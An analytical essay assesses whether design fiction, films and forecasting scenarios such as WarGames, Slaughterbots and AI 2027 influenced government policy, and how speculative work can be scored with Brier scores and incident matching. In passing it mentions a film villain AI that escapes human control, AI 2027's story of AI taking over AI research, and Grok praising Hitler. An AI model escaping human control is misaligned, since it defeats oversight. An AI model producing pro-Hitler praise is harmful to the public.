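Some answers are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose a researcher starts by giving the form a 10 per cent chance of having caused the new clause, or odds of one to nine. An official then tells a newspaper that the form made a great impression. He would be 90 per cent likely to say this if the form had mattered, but perhaps 60 per cent likely to say it if it had not, because it makes a good story. The odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability reaches only 14 per cent. Suppose instead that the researcher finds that the clause was missing from Monday's draft, officials saw the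 form on Wednesday, and the clause was in Friday's draft. If this sequence had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the form mattered and a 5 per cent chance if it did not, the odds rise twelvefold and the probability reaches 57 per cent.

Only one of the five cases below, an exhibition for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is design fiction made for policymakers. *Slaughterbots* is a campaign film about an invented weapon, so it also fits the broader definitions of design fiction. *WarGames* and *Mission: Impossible* are feature films, and *AI 2027* is a scenario by forecasters. These three are useful for comparison because two presidents and a vice-president saw or read them, and few designers reach such an audience.

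### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

On 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a new game and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*, Reagan described the plot in detail at a meeting about missiles four days later. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984, after fifteen months of memos and working groups, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of telecommunications and computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) presents this as a leading example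 of science fiction that directly shaped policy.

Part of the story can be checked against declassified papers. One is an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the CIA routing sheet that comes with it, a National Security Council staff member had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The draft it discussed a week later also covered computers, which the sheet's author thought "significantly changes the scope". The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* lists this extension first among the changes from the 1977 directive and notes that it would cover even word processors.

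The timing and the new content are what we would expect if the film had mattered, but neither the draft nor the routing sheet mentions it. Presidents do not usually cite films in directives, so its absence from the draft means little. Its absence from the routing sheet is slightly stronger evidence against the film's influence, because the sheet's author was warning the CIA's deputy director about a controversial plan. If he knew that the president had personally asked about the subject, he had good reason to mention it.

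The next few months also look more like a contest between agencies than officials carrying out a president's wish. Later papers from the CIA (1983), which run into February 1984, describe how the deputy director got computer security removed from the draft. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, then wrote a new draft that reportedly contained "all the things we were against". Reed (1985) testified to Congress in *Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies* that the Defense Department had developed the directive and that its drafters had faced "an uphill struggle" to get it issued. Reed worked for Congress's auditors and had spoken to some of the drafters.

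The final text owes little to the film's plot. An undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* would have protected information whose loss could affect "the rights of US persons". In the signed version (1984), the test is harm to national security. That version describes a threat mainly from foreign intelligence services, and possibly from terrorists and criminals, but does not mention teenagers.

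In Kaplan's account, Vessey could answer so quickly because he had taken the president's question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with the NSA. NSDD-145 made the holder of Latham's post chairman of a new interagency committee, and made the NSA's director the national manager for computer security. People who already wanted more authority over government computers may have found the president's question a convenient opening. That would reconcile the anecdote with the papers, because the film would have affected when they acted more than what they proposed.

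They had plenty of other reasons to act. The engineer Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone who got into one part of a computer network could get into the rest. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a Ford administration directive that gave the NSA a role in protecting private networks. Reed's agency had called for clearer rules on protecting sensitive information in 1982. Congress was also considering a computer crime bill. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on it in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened.

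A rival explanation is the break-ins by the 414s, a group of young hackers from Wisconsin who got into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. The break-ins received national attention in 1983. A House subcommittee held three days of hearings that autumn, and its first witness was a 17-year-old member of the group. The resulting report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), notes that the subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames*, whereas the White House's records apparently do not mention the film. The rival explanation is not fully separate from the film, because the hackers had named an account at Los Alamos "Joshua", after the password in *WarGames*.

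Reagan's question probably sped up work that the NSA and the Pentagon wanted to do anyway. But members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency control over civilian computers, and Kaplan writes that the issue vanished from high-level politics for about twelve years.

The most useful effect of *WarGames* may have been to bring Ware's warning about computer security to Reagan, who would never have read it. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes worried that a military computer would be closed to outside phone lines. Ware told them that officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends, which helped make the film plausible. Officials had been able to read Ware's paper, which made the same point, for sixteen years before Reagan saw the film.

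### Polluted air for the UAE's ministers

The Future Energy Lab was not about AI, but the claims made for it are among the strongest for design fiction in government. Superflux, the studio behind *Our Friends Electric*, produced much of the project for the UAE's Ministry of Energy and the Prime Minister's Office. According to Superflux's *The Future Energy Lab* (2017), the audience included the prime minister, the head of the cabinet and the heads of utility companies. They used a model city to explore five possible futures. In one, the country kept burning fossil fuels, and visitors could smell the air of 2020, 2028 and 2034. The studio mixed the air samples from fine particles, ozone and other pollutants, based on emissions projections, and found them impossible to inhale even in small amounts.

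Other futures were more pleasant. Visitors could handle a souvenir model of a magnetic train linking Abu Dhabi to London, learn about an honour for people who saved energy, or ask a holographic adviser about a fund for their children's future. A second company, Rorosoro, supplied an energy simulator and a role-playing game.

Superflux writes that the work produced "immediate, actionable insights" towards achieving the National Energy Strategy 2050, "announced soon after", under which the government would invest $163 billion in renewables. The studio's co-founder Anab Jain goes further in a May 2017 essay, *Can Speculative Evidence Inform Decision Making?*, calling such artefacts "powerful catalysts for directly informing energy policy".

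Superflux links to a tweet by the prime minister and a video of the event, so his attendance is easy to believe. But the claim of influence rests on the studio's word, much as the Moral Machine's influence on the rules for self-driving cars rests largely on its creators' word. Superflux does not quote a minister who changed his mind or compare two drafts of a policy.

The phrase "soon after" weakens the case that the Lab influenced the strategy. The government announced the strategy in January 2017, so the Lab must have taken place by the first days of that month to precede it. A ministry can't work out a national energy plan to 2050 in a few weeks, so most of the drafting had probably happened before the Lab. This fits Superflux's own description, in which the ministry supplied the economic data for the studio's city and the exhibition showed the effects of "new energy policies" that somebody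 had presumably already proposed.

The content of the strategy does not clearly show the influence of the air samples either. It gave renewables and nuclear power half of the energy mix for 2050, gas 38 per cent and coal 12 per cent. The coal share might have been larger without the exhibition, but only a dated draft could show that. If the Lab did help, it may have done so by persuading utility bosses to support a plan that the ministry had largely settled. That would be useful to a government, and it would also fit Superflux's more careful wording, which refers to achieving the strategy rather than writing it.

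### *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations

In the film *Slaughterbots*, swarms of tiny drones kill thousands of people for their political beliefs. Academics and activists released it in November 2017, the same month that a group of government experts first met formally in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the World Economic Forum's *Science fiction could save us from bad technology*, the film drew more than three million views and "put pressure on diplomats" at the talks. The article does not name any diplomat who was pressured or any government that changed its position.

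The film could not have caused the talks, because governments had already agreed in December 2016 to set up the expert group. Campaigners had been demanding a ban since at least April 2013, when some of them took a robot to the Houses of Parliament in London. At most, the film might have affected what diplomats said at the talks.

The film's influence is hard to judge from the group's results. The group works by consensus, so a film could persuade nearly every delegation without producing a rule. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 governments gave it until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. Delegates at the 2026 meetings had nine more years of evidence to draw on, including the heavy use of drones in Ukraine. Crediting a short film with the outcome, or blaming it for the lack of one, would require separating its effect from these other influences.

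A researcher could still test the narrower claim that the film influenced the agenda, because governments publish many of their statements to the group. The film focuses on small, cheap weapons that pick out people by a profile, while much of the earlier discussion concerned how much control a commander keeps over a weapon. It would be reasonable to credit the film with influencing the agenda if delegations started to raise cheap swarms and profiling soon after November 2017, especially if those that had attended a screening did so first.

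### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the factor was the latest *Mission: Impossible* film. Biden had watched it at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a sentient AI that has escaped human control.

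Bruce Reed made a more modest claim to the Associated Press. He said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before he saw the film, he then "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed was joking about a man who was already worried. He also said that AI had "impressed and alarmed" Biden before that evening, and attributed this to fake images of the president and his dog, bad poetry, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

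Hagy and Jones report that the order had been months in the making and that nobody had said when Biden watched the film, which premiered on 12 July. The Regulatory Review's *Examining the New Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* likewise places the viewing amid months of discussion. The order also built on the administration's earlier outline for an "AI Bill of Rights" and on voluntary safety commitments it had obtained from leading companies.

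The order's content does not support the claim that the film influenced it. The order required some developers to report safety tests to the government, and directed agencies to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, on bias in hiring and housing, and on their own use of AI. Few of these subjects appear in the film. The film's AI does imitate a friend's voice to mislead Tom Cruise's character, but Biden had already heard voice cloning for himself, so he had a reason to want labels regardless of the film.

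The film may have made Biden more impatient. According to his chief of staff, Biden said the government could not move at its normal pace, and a president in a hurry can shorten drafting by weeks. Dated schedules from before and after the viewing would show whether this happened. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so any effect on its timing mattered for less than fifteen months.

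### *AI 2027* and the vice-president

Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which was published that April. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance did engage with the scenario, whose plot centers on a race between the two countries, but this was not a policy decision, and policy then moved the other way. In July 2025 the administration published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. Someone could argue that Vance had still drawn a lesson from the scenario, that the United States should win. Readers can use the same text to support either pausing AI development or speeding it up, depending on which character they fear more.

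Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the others who wrote the scenario evidently did not think their warning had been enough. In July 2026 they and their colleagues published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement and a verified slowdown. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Axios judged that the Trump administration had by then just come around to the idea of AI safety. This was more than a year after Vance read the scenario, and AI systems had become far more capable in the meantime.

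One possible effect of *AI 2027* in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had proposed delaying superintelligence, whereas the bill would outlaw it. Crediting the scenario with the bill would require a staff memo, an early draft or a sponsor's statement that names the scenario. A general resemblance would not be enough, because many other people had been calling for a ban. The accuracy of the scenario's forecasts is a separate question, since officials can act on a bad forecast or ignore a good one.

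### The same questions for all five

| Case | Kind of work | Seen before the decision? | In the records? | Did the content change to match? | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and NSDD-145 | Feature film, for comparison | Yes, 15 months before | Yes in Congress, but not in the directive or the 1983 draft | Partly. Computers came in, but foreign spies were the main concern. | Probably, though perhaps later |
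| Future Energy Lab and the UAE's energy strategy | Design fiction | Yes, by the studio's account | Only in the studio's own | Unclear. The plan kept gas and coal. | Very probably |
| *Slaughterbots* and the UN talks | Design fiction made for a campaign | It came out as the formal talks began | Supporters assert an effect without naming a delegation | Nobody has shown a change | The talks would have |
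| *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's AI order | Feature film, for comparison | Yes, but on an unknown date during the drafting | A remark to reporters | No clear sign | Almost certainly |
| *AI 2027* and US policy | Forecasters' scenario, for comparison | Vance read it | An interview, but no known decision | No. Policy first moved the other way. | There is no decision to explain |

The best-documented case is a Hollywood film from 1983, largely because the government has declassified the relevant records. Weak evidence for newer works therefore may not mean they had no influence. If Biden's staff wrote a memo about *Mission: Impossible*, it may not be public for decades. The UAE exhibition, however, was a commissioned project with a known audience, and its sponsors could release a draft at any time if it supported the studio's claim.

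Government units that commission speculative work are much better placed to collect such evidence. New America mentions the US Army Cyber Institute's graphic novels about future threats, and science fiction that the Marines use to imagine future wars. In Britain, civil servants at Policy Lab have used speculative design to help departments discuss future services. The EU Policy Lab, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has had design students make objects from imagined futures of government. These examples show that officials find the method worth using, but neither Policy Lab nor its EU counterpart seems to have published a case in which an artefact changed a rule or a budget for AI.

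A design lab could collect evidence of whether an artefact changed policy with little effort. Before showing the artefact to a policy team, the lab would ask the team to save its current draft and write down which parts it expected to change. Six months later, someone outside the lab would compare the new draft with the old one and ask the team about each difference. If several similar teams took part, the lab could show the artefact to half of them first and give the others an ordinary briefing on the same risks. This comparison would be better than process tracing because it would include teams that had not seen the artefact.

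### Distorted priorities and the interests of sponsors

A story that can influence a president can also influence him in the wrong direction, as the 1983 hearings suggest. The House subcommittee found that the media "consistently focuses" on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from authorized users. Ware told its members that insiders had committed most of the crimes in one large collection of cases. The break-in at Los Alamos had succeeded because nobody had changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual. A film about these more ordinary risks might have served the country better, though it might not have found an audience.

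However, the subcommittee reached this finding after watching a clip from the film. It had also called experts from government, banks and computer companies, who corrected the impression the clip might have left. Reagan similarly asked Vessey whether the plot was realistic and waited a week for the answer. In both cases the film prompted a question, and people with relevant knowledge answered it before anyone wrote a rule.

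Reagan was less careful about missile defence. In March 1983, a few months before he saw *WarGames*, he announced a plan for weapons that would shoot down Soviet missiles. According to New America, he took language for the speech directly from the reports of a council led by the science fiction writers Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven, and hardly consulted his own experts. One White House technical adviser later called the plan "just nutty". The government spent billions of dollars on it and got very little from it.

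A direct match between the council's reports and Reagan's speech would be stronger evidence of influence than any of the five cases provides. The case is an awkward success for advocates of fiction in government, although Reagan was apparently moved by policy reports and not a novel. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, who also wrote science fiction, were among the plan's critics. The mistake was failing to check whether the plan would work, and a president can make that mistake as easily after seeing a consultant's slides as after reading a story.

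Supporters of design fiction can also reply that policymakers were already hearing stories about the future. According to the World Economic Forum's article, companies publicly offer only positive visions of their technology, such as driverless cars that solve every transport problem and never suffer a cyberattack. An official who refuses to consider pessimistic fictions may therefore see only optimistic ones. This is a good reason to show officials more than one possible future, but it does not justify giving a frightening story more weight than the evidence supports.

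Frightening stories about AI can also serve the companies that build it. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the historian Jill Lepore to criticise industry advocates who describe AI as incredibly dangerous and then insist that they must build it as fast as possible, or who call it ungovernable and conclude that only the industry can regulate it. Finn founded a university centre that promotes science fiction as a way to think about the future, so he is not hostile to the method. If he is right, a film about a runaway AI may make lawmakers more willing to hand authority to the firms that claim to understand AI.

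But alarming stories can serve different interests. Kokotajlo and his colleagues tell a story at least as alarming as the industry's, and they conclude that governments should slow the companies down and make them disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training). These measures seem unlikely to benefit OpenAI. To judge whose interests a fiction serves, a reader can ask who would gain money or authority from its proposed remedy. NSDD-145 deserves some suspicion by that test, because the NSA helped to write the directive, which put the agency in charge.

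The UAE exhibition raises the problem in a milder form. The ministry that paid for it was about to announce a large investment in renewables. The exhibition gave the future without such a change an unbearable smell and presented another future with a toy train. Kirby's film-makers used the same technique when they showed a need for the artificial heart and left out its risks. Superflux did add some balance by showing the costs and emissions of all five futures on an extra screen. Still, ministers experienced the drawbacks of fossil fuels through smell and only read about the cost of the alternatives.

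## Checking speculative work against later events and decisions

The UAE's ministers smelled a sample meant to represent the air of 2020, and anyone with the country's pollution records could now check how accurate it was. But the sample depicted a future that the ministry wanted to avoid. People who make speculative work often hope to change the events that would test it, which makes the work harder to score, though not impossible.

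### Scoring a list of harms

A workshop usually produces a list of harms. Scoring the list requires a record of later harms that is independent of the participants, such as an incident database (a public collection of reports about AI failures). Precision is the share of listed harms that appear in the database, and recall is the share of incident types in the database that the participants had listed.

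Suppose participants name 40 harms that AI might cause in benefits offices. Over the next three years, a database records 30 types of incident in such offices, and 12 of them match a harm on the list.

Precision = 12 / 40 = 30 per cent

Recall = 12 / 30 = 40 per cent

Participants could raise their recall by naming everything they could think of, but their precision would probably drop, so researchers should report both. Zhao and colleagues measured coverage with entropy, which has no similar check against indiscriminate naming.

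These percentages mean little without a comparison. Suppose an official, without using any fiction, writes a checklist of 20 harms from existing guidance, and 10 of them match. The checklist has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 33 per cent. If eight of those 10 are also on the workshop's list, the workshop found four types of incident that the checklist missed. An office that already has the checklist should care mainly about those four. If the lists share no other harms, the office would have to look into 32 additional harms to find the four, or eight for each match. The extra work might be worthwhile if one of the four is eviction, and a waste of time if all four are spelling mistakes in letters.

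Databases are incomplete, and some harms are more likely than others to be recorded. A journalist may write about software that insults a claimant but never hear from a claimant who goes without money for 28 days. If a workshop correctly predicted the second harm, its precision score would fall because the database would have no matching record. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding the office's appeal files to the record.

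Checking a list of predicted harms against an incident database requires a rule for what counts as a match. "People lose money" would match many of the incidents. A stricter rule could require the predicted harm and the incident to match on who suffered, what happened to them and what the system did to cause it. The list also needs an end date before anyone can call its unmatched harms wrong, because a harm that has not appeared after three years may appear in the fourth.

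### Scoring dated claims

When speculative work gives dates, its makers can also give each event a probability. The Brier score is then the mean of (p − o)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the event's probability and o is 1 if the event happened by its date and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).

Suppose the makers of a scenario about the benefits office give five events a probability of 0.8 each, and three of them happen. Each event that happened contributes (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04, and each of the other two contributes 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.64. The score is

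(3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 5 = 0.28.

Someone who knew nothing about the office and answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the makers' score. The makers were overconfident, since they would have scored 0.24 by answering 0.6 every time.

The Brier score encourages honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is q, a forecaster who states p should expect a score of (p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. A designer who wants to alarm an audience, however, has an incentive to exaggerate.

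Five events are too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy. Even if each had an independent 0.8 chance of happening, three or fewer would happen about 26 per cent of the time. If a fourth had happened, the Brier score would have improved from 0.28 to 0.16.

Many AI forecasters use simpler grades. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if each partial hit earns half a point. Neither figure accounts for how hard the predictions were, so a forecaster could score well by making only easy ones, such as that AI companies will release new models.

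### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to check than most speculative works about AI because it is full of dates and numbers. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people.

*AI 2027* follows one path and gives few probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised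 revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

The overall figure is an average by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a higher figure, 0.75. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, prefers the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. By July 2026, newer data had raised the category average to about 0.75 as well.

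A grade can also change when forecasters revise their starting point. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the group had given itself only 17 per cent for its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI software research. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown at about the expected rate, but that they now thought it had started from a lower level. For example, a forecaster might believe that a quantity is 1.2 and predict that it will reach 1.5. If it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.3, it gains the predicted 0.3 but ends up only a third of the way from 1.2 to 1.5.

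By late 2026, the *AI 2027* scenario looked too fast on one important measure and too slow on another. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at coding tasks of about three working weeks. Horizons are shorter when the required success rate is higher, so public models seem to be well behind that forecast. But METR had switched to new, harder tasks, and the scenario is mostly about models that a company keeps to itself.

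*AI 2027* now seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of more than 0.92, and the story published in April 2025 was closer than the mathematical model from August 2026. They singled out this result because it surprised them, so it is not a fair sample of their accuracy.

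METR's estimate is uncertain, and a factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

Anthropic published figures on its own AI development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company's model Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, and a copy of Claude did the rating behind these figures. In the scenario, every researcher at the leading company manages a team of AIs in January 2027. The scenario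 gives no threshold, so readers could disagree about whether 26 per cent matches it.

Some claims are easier to check than others. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the stock market rises 30 per cent in 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The first claim can be checked against share prices on 31 December. The second is harder to score, because someone would have to decide whether to count a crowd of 8,000, or one that had mainly come to protest about electricity bills. In the scenario, China also begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. Its leaders could make that decision in secret, but the giant data centre planned for the Tianwan nuclear power plant in the scenario would be hard to hide.

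Most of these claims concern capabilities and money, not harm. The scenario's worst events, such as China's theft of an American model, are set in 2027 or later. Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded one claim about harm, their prediction that by late 2025 AI systems in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They name the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample. The result is unclear because a footnote to the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of Grok's.

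### Revised dates and a critic's verdict

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the AI 2027 scenario at the time as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". After its authors later lengthened their forecast timelines, Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term".

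The authors have since revised their forecasts again. A median in the table is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening.

| Date | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 was the likeliest single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028. |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029. |
| April 2026 | That median had moved to mid-2028. |
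| August 2026 | Forecasts were slightly shorter. Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. |
| November 2026 | All of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not a single series. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave faster progress in coding as the main reason for the change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers. The November change came mostly from METR's report.

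These revisions mean that Marcus announced the postponement too early, but they don't refute him, because they are only forecasts. His claim about Trump's second term has a deadline of January 2029, when the term ends, and he expressed no doubt about it. If we read the claim as a probability of zero, his score will be either 0 or 1.

Marcus also argued that the future was far more likely to depart from the scenario than to follow it exactly. This is true of every detailed story, by the conjunction rule, so we can't use it to judge whether the main claim is wrong.

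Some of the confusion comes from the title *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that he and his colleagues had always given probabilities spread over several years, with medians later than 2027. One of them, replying to a sceptic's post called *My AI predictions for 2027*, described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that events would move more slowly. Few readers would have known that from the title. A short table of probabilities beside the story would have prevented much of the argument.

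### The scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier, rougher scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it correctly predicted models that reason step by step in text, systems that give better answers when they compute for longer, sweeping US controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take the piece for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

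The praise for the 2021 scenario comes from a blog by Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, and the list of successes comes from the same team. They concede that the scenario also got many things wrong. Readers pay attention to it partly because it did well. If a hundred people had published scenarios that year, one or two might have looked impressive by luck. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the success of four specific technical and political predictions, but nobody can say how unlikely without seeing the other scenarios.

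Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021. He foresaw much of the technology but overestimated a harm he expected from it. One case can't establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect similar errors in other forecasts, because progress in computing often follows steady trends, while harm also depends on how people react, and they may ignore the propaganda.

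### Several scenarios instead of one

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself quickly or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario lists its assumptions, and policymakers are meant to test their plans against all five. CFG was in contact with the *AI 2027* team while working on the scenarios.

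Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on a first estimate of risk and never revise it.

However, a varied set of scenarios is hard to prove wrong, because something in it will fit almost any outcome. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), says that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain parts of each. A planner can still use such a set, but its makers can't claim to have foreseen whichever part comes true.

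Individual scenarios can still turn out wrong. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of good data and investment nearly halts progress by late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that time horizons double every 3.6 months. A ministry that gave the five scenarios equal attention in 2025 would now have good reason to give this one less. If CFG had assigned each scenario a probability, the ministry could also score the accuracy of the whole set.

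### Harms that somebody prevented

Suppose the benefits office reads the workshop's list of 40 harms and fixes five faults that would otherwise have caused incidents. Those five harms never reach the database, which leaves 12 matches among 30 types of incident, so the list has a precision of 30 per cent and a recall of 40 per cent. The list would have scored higher if the office had ignored it, with 17 matches among 35 types of incident, a precision of 42.5 per cent and a recall of about 49 per cent.

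One remedy is to look at similar offices that never saw the list. If claimants there go without rent money while this office's claimants do not, the warning was probably right. Another is to make the claim conditional. A designer could write that if payments stop during a review, at least one claimant in ten will fall behind with the rent. If the office keeps paying, nobody scores the claim. Lifland and colleagues similarly make their forecasts conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. GO-Science leaves British government action out of its scenarios so that officials can test policies against them.

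Makers of speculative work could wrongly claim to have prevented every harm that did not occur. They should get credit only if they can point to a decision that would have stopped the harm and to records linking that decision to their work.

A warning can also help cause what it describes. In February 2026 a small investment research firm, Citrini Research, published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI agents replace white-collar workers and consumer spending collapses. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the story may have been partly responsible for a fall in share prices that week. If Citrini had predicted such a fall, the prediction would have counted as correct even though the story may have helped cause it.

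### Vague claims and scorers who know the outcome

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded many of the scenario's vaguer sentences with remarks such as "this seems correct". To their credit, they marked one prediction as easy because it was already true when they published it. But they were grading their own sentences and already knew what had happened, and people who know an outcome tend to find that earlier statements pointed to it. A phrase such as "beginning to transform their professions" also fits many outcomes.

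Makers can deal with part of this problem by registering their claims with someone else before the events, along with the dates, the sources for checking them and the rules for borderline cases. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people forecast named measures and the organisers checked the forecasts after the year ended. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another forecast of AGI by 2027, also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

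A registered forecast can still be hard to check, because the measures change. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that METR's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. When a model released early that year reached about 12 hours, the forecaster decided that 24 hours had been too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast but comes from harder tasks, so the models might have passed 40 hours on the old ones. Forecasters should therefore specify which version of a test they will be judged on.

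People can agree on a definition and still disagree about whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy describes a threshold of dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

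Blind coding is the best protection against scorers who want a particular answer. The person who matches listed harms to incidents should not know which harms came from a design fiction workshop and which from a checklist. Scorers of a scenario usually know what has happened, but an organiser can hide the source of each sentence by mixing in sentences from rival scenarios and removing the names. If scorers find that sentences from "Plateau" describe 2026 as well as those from *AI 2027* do, the sentences are too vague to credit either scenario with foresight.

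### Scenario scrutiny

A scenario can also help test a plan, whether or not the scenario's events ever happen. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better, asking at each step what happens next. If the writer can't do this, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

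A proposal might let claimants appeal to a human officer, who must reply within 28 days. In a story about this proposal, a software update wrongly cuts 3,000 payments, and 900 of the claimants appeal that week. The office has two officers, who can each review 20 cases a day. They have about 20 working days before the deadline, so they can review about 800 cases. About 100 people receive no answer in time, even if the officers handle no other appeals. In practice, the officers would probably start approving the software's decisions without reading the files. The proposal needs either more officers or a rule that one proven error corrects all 3,000 payments.

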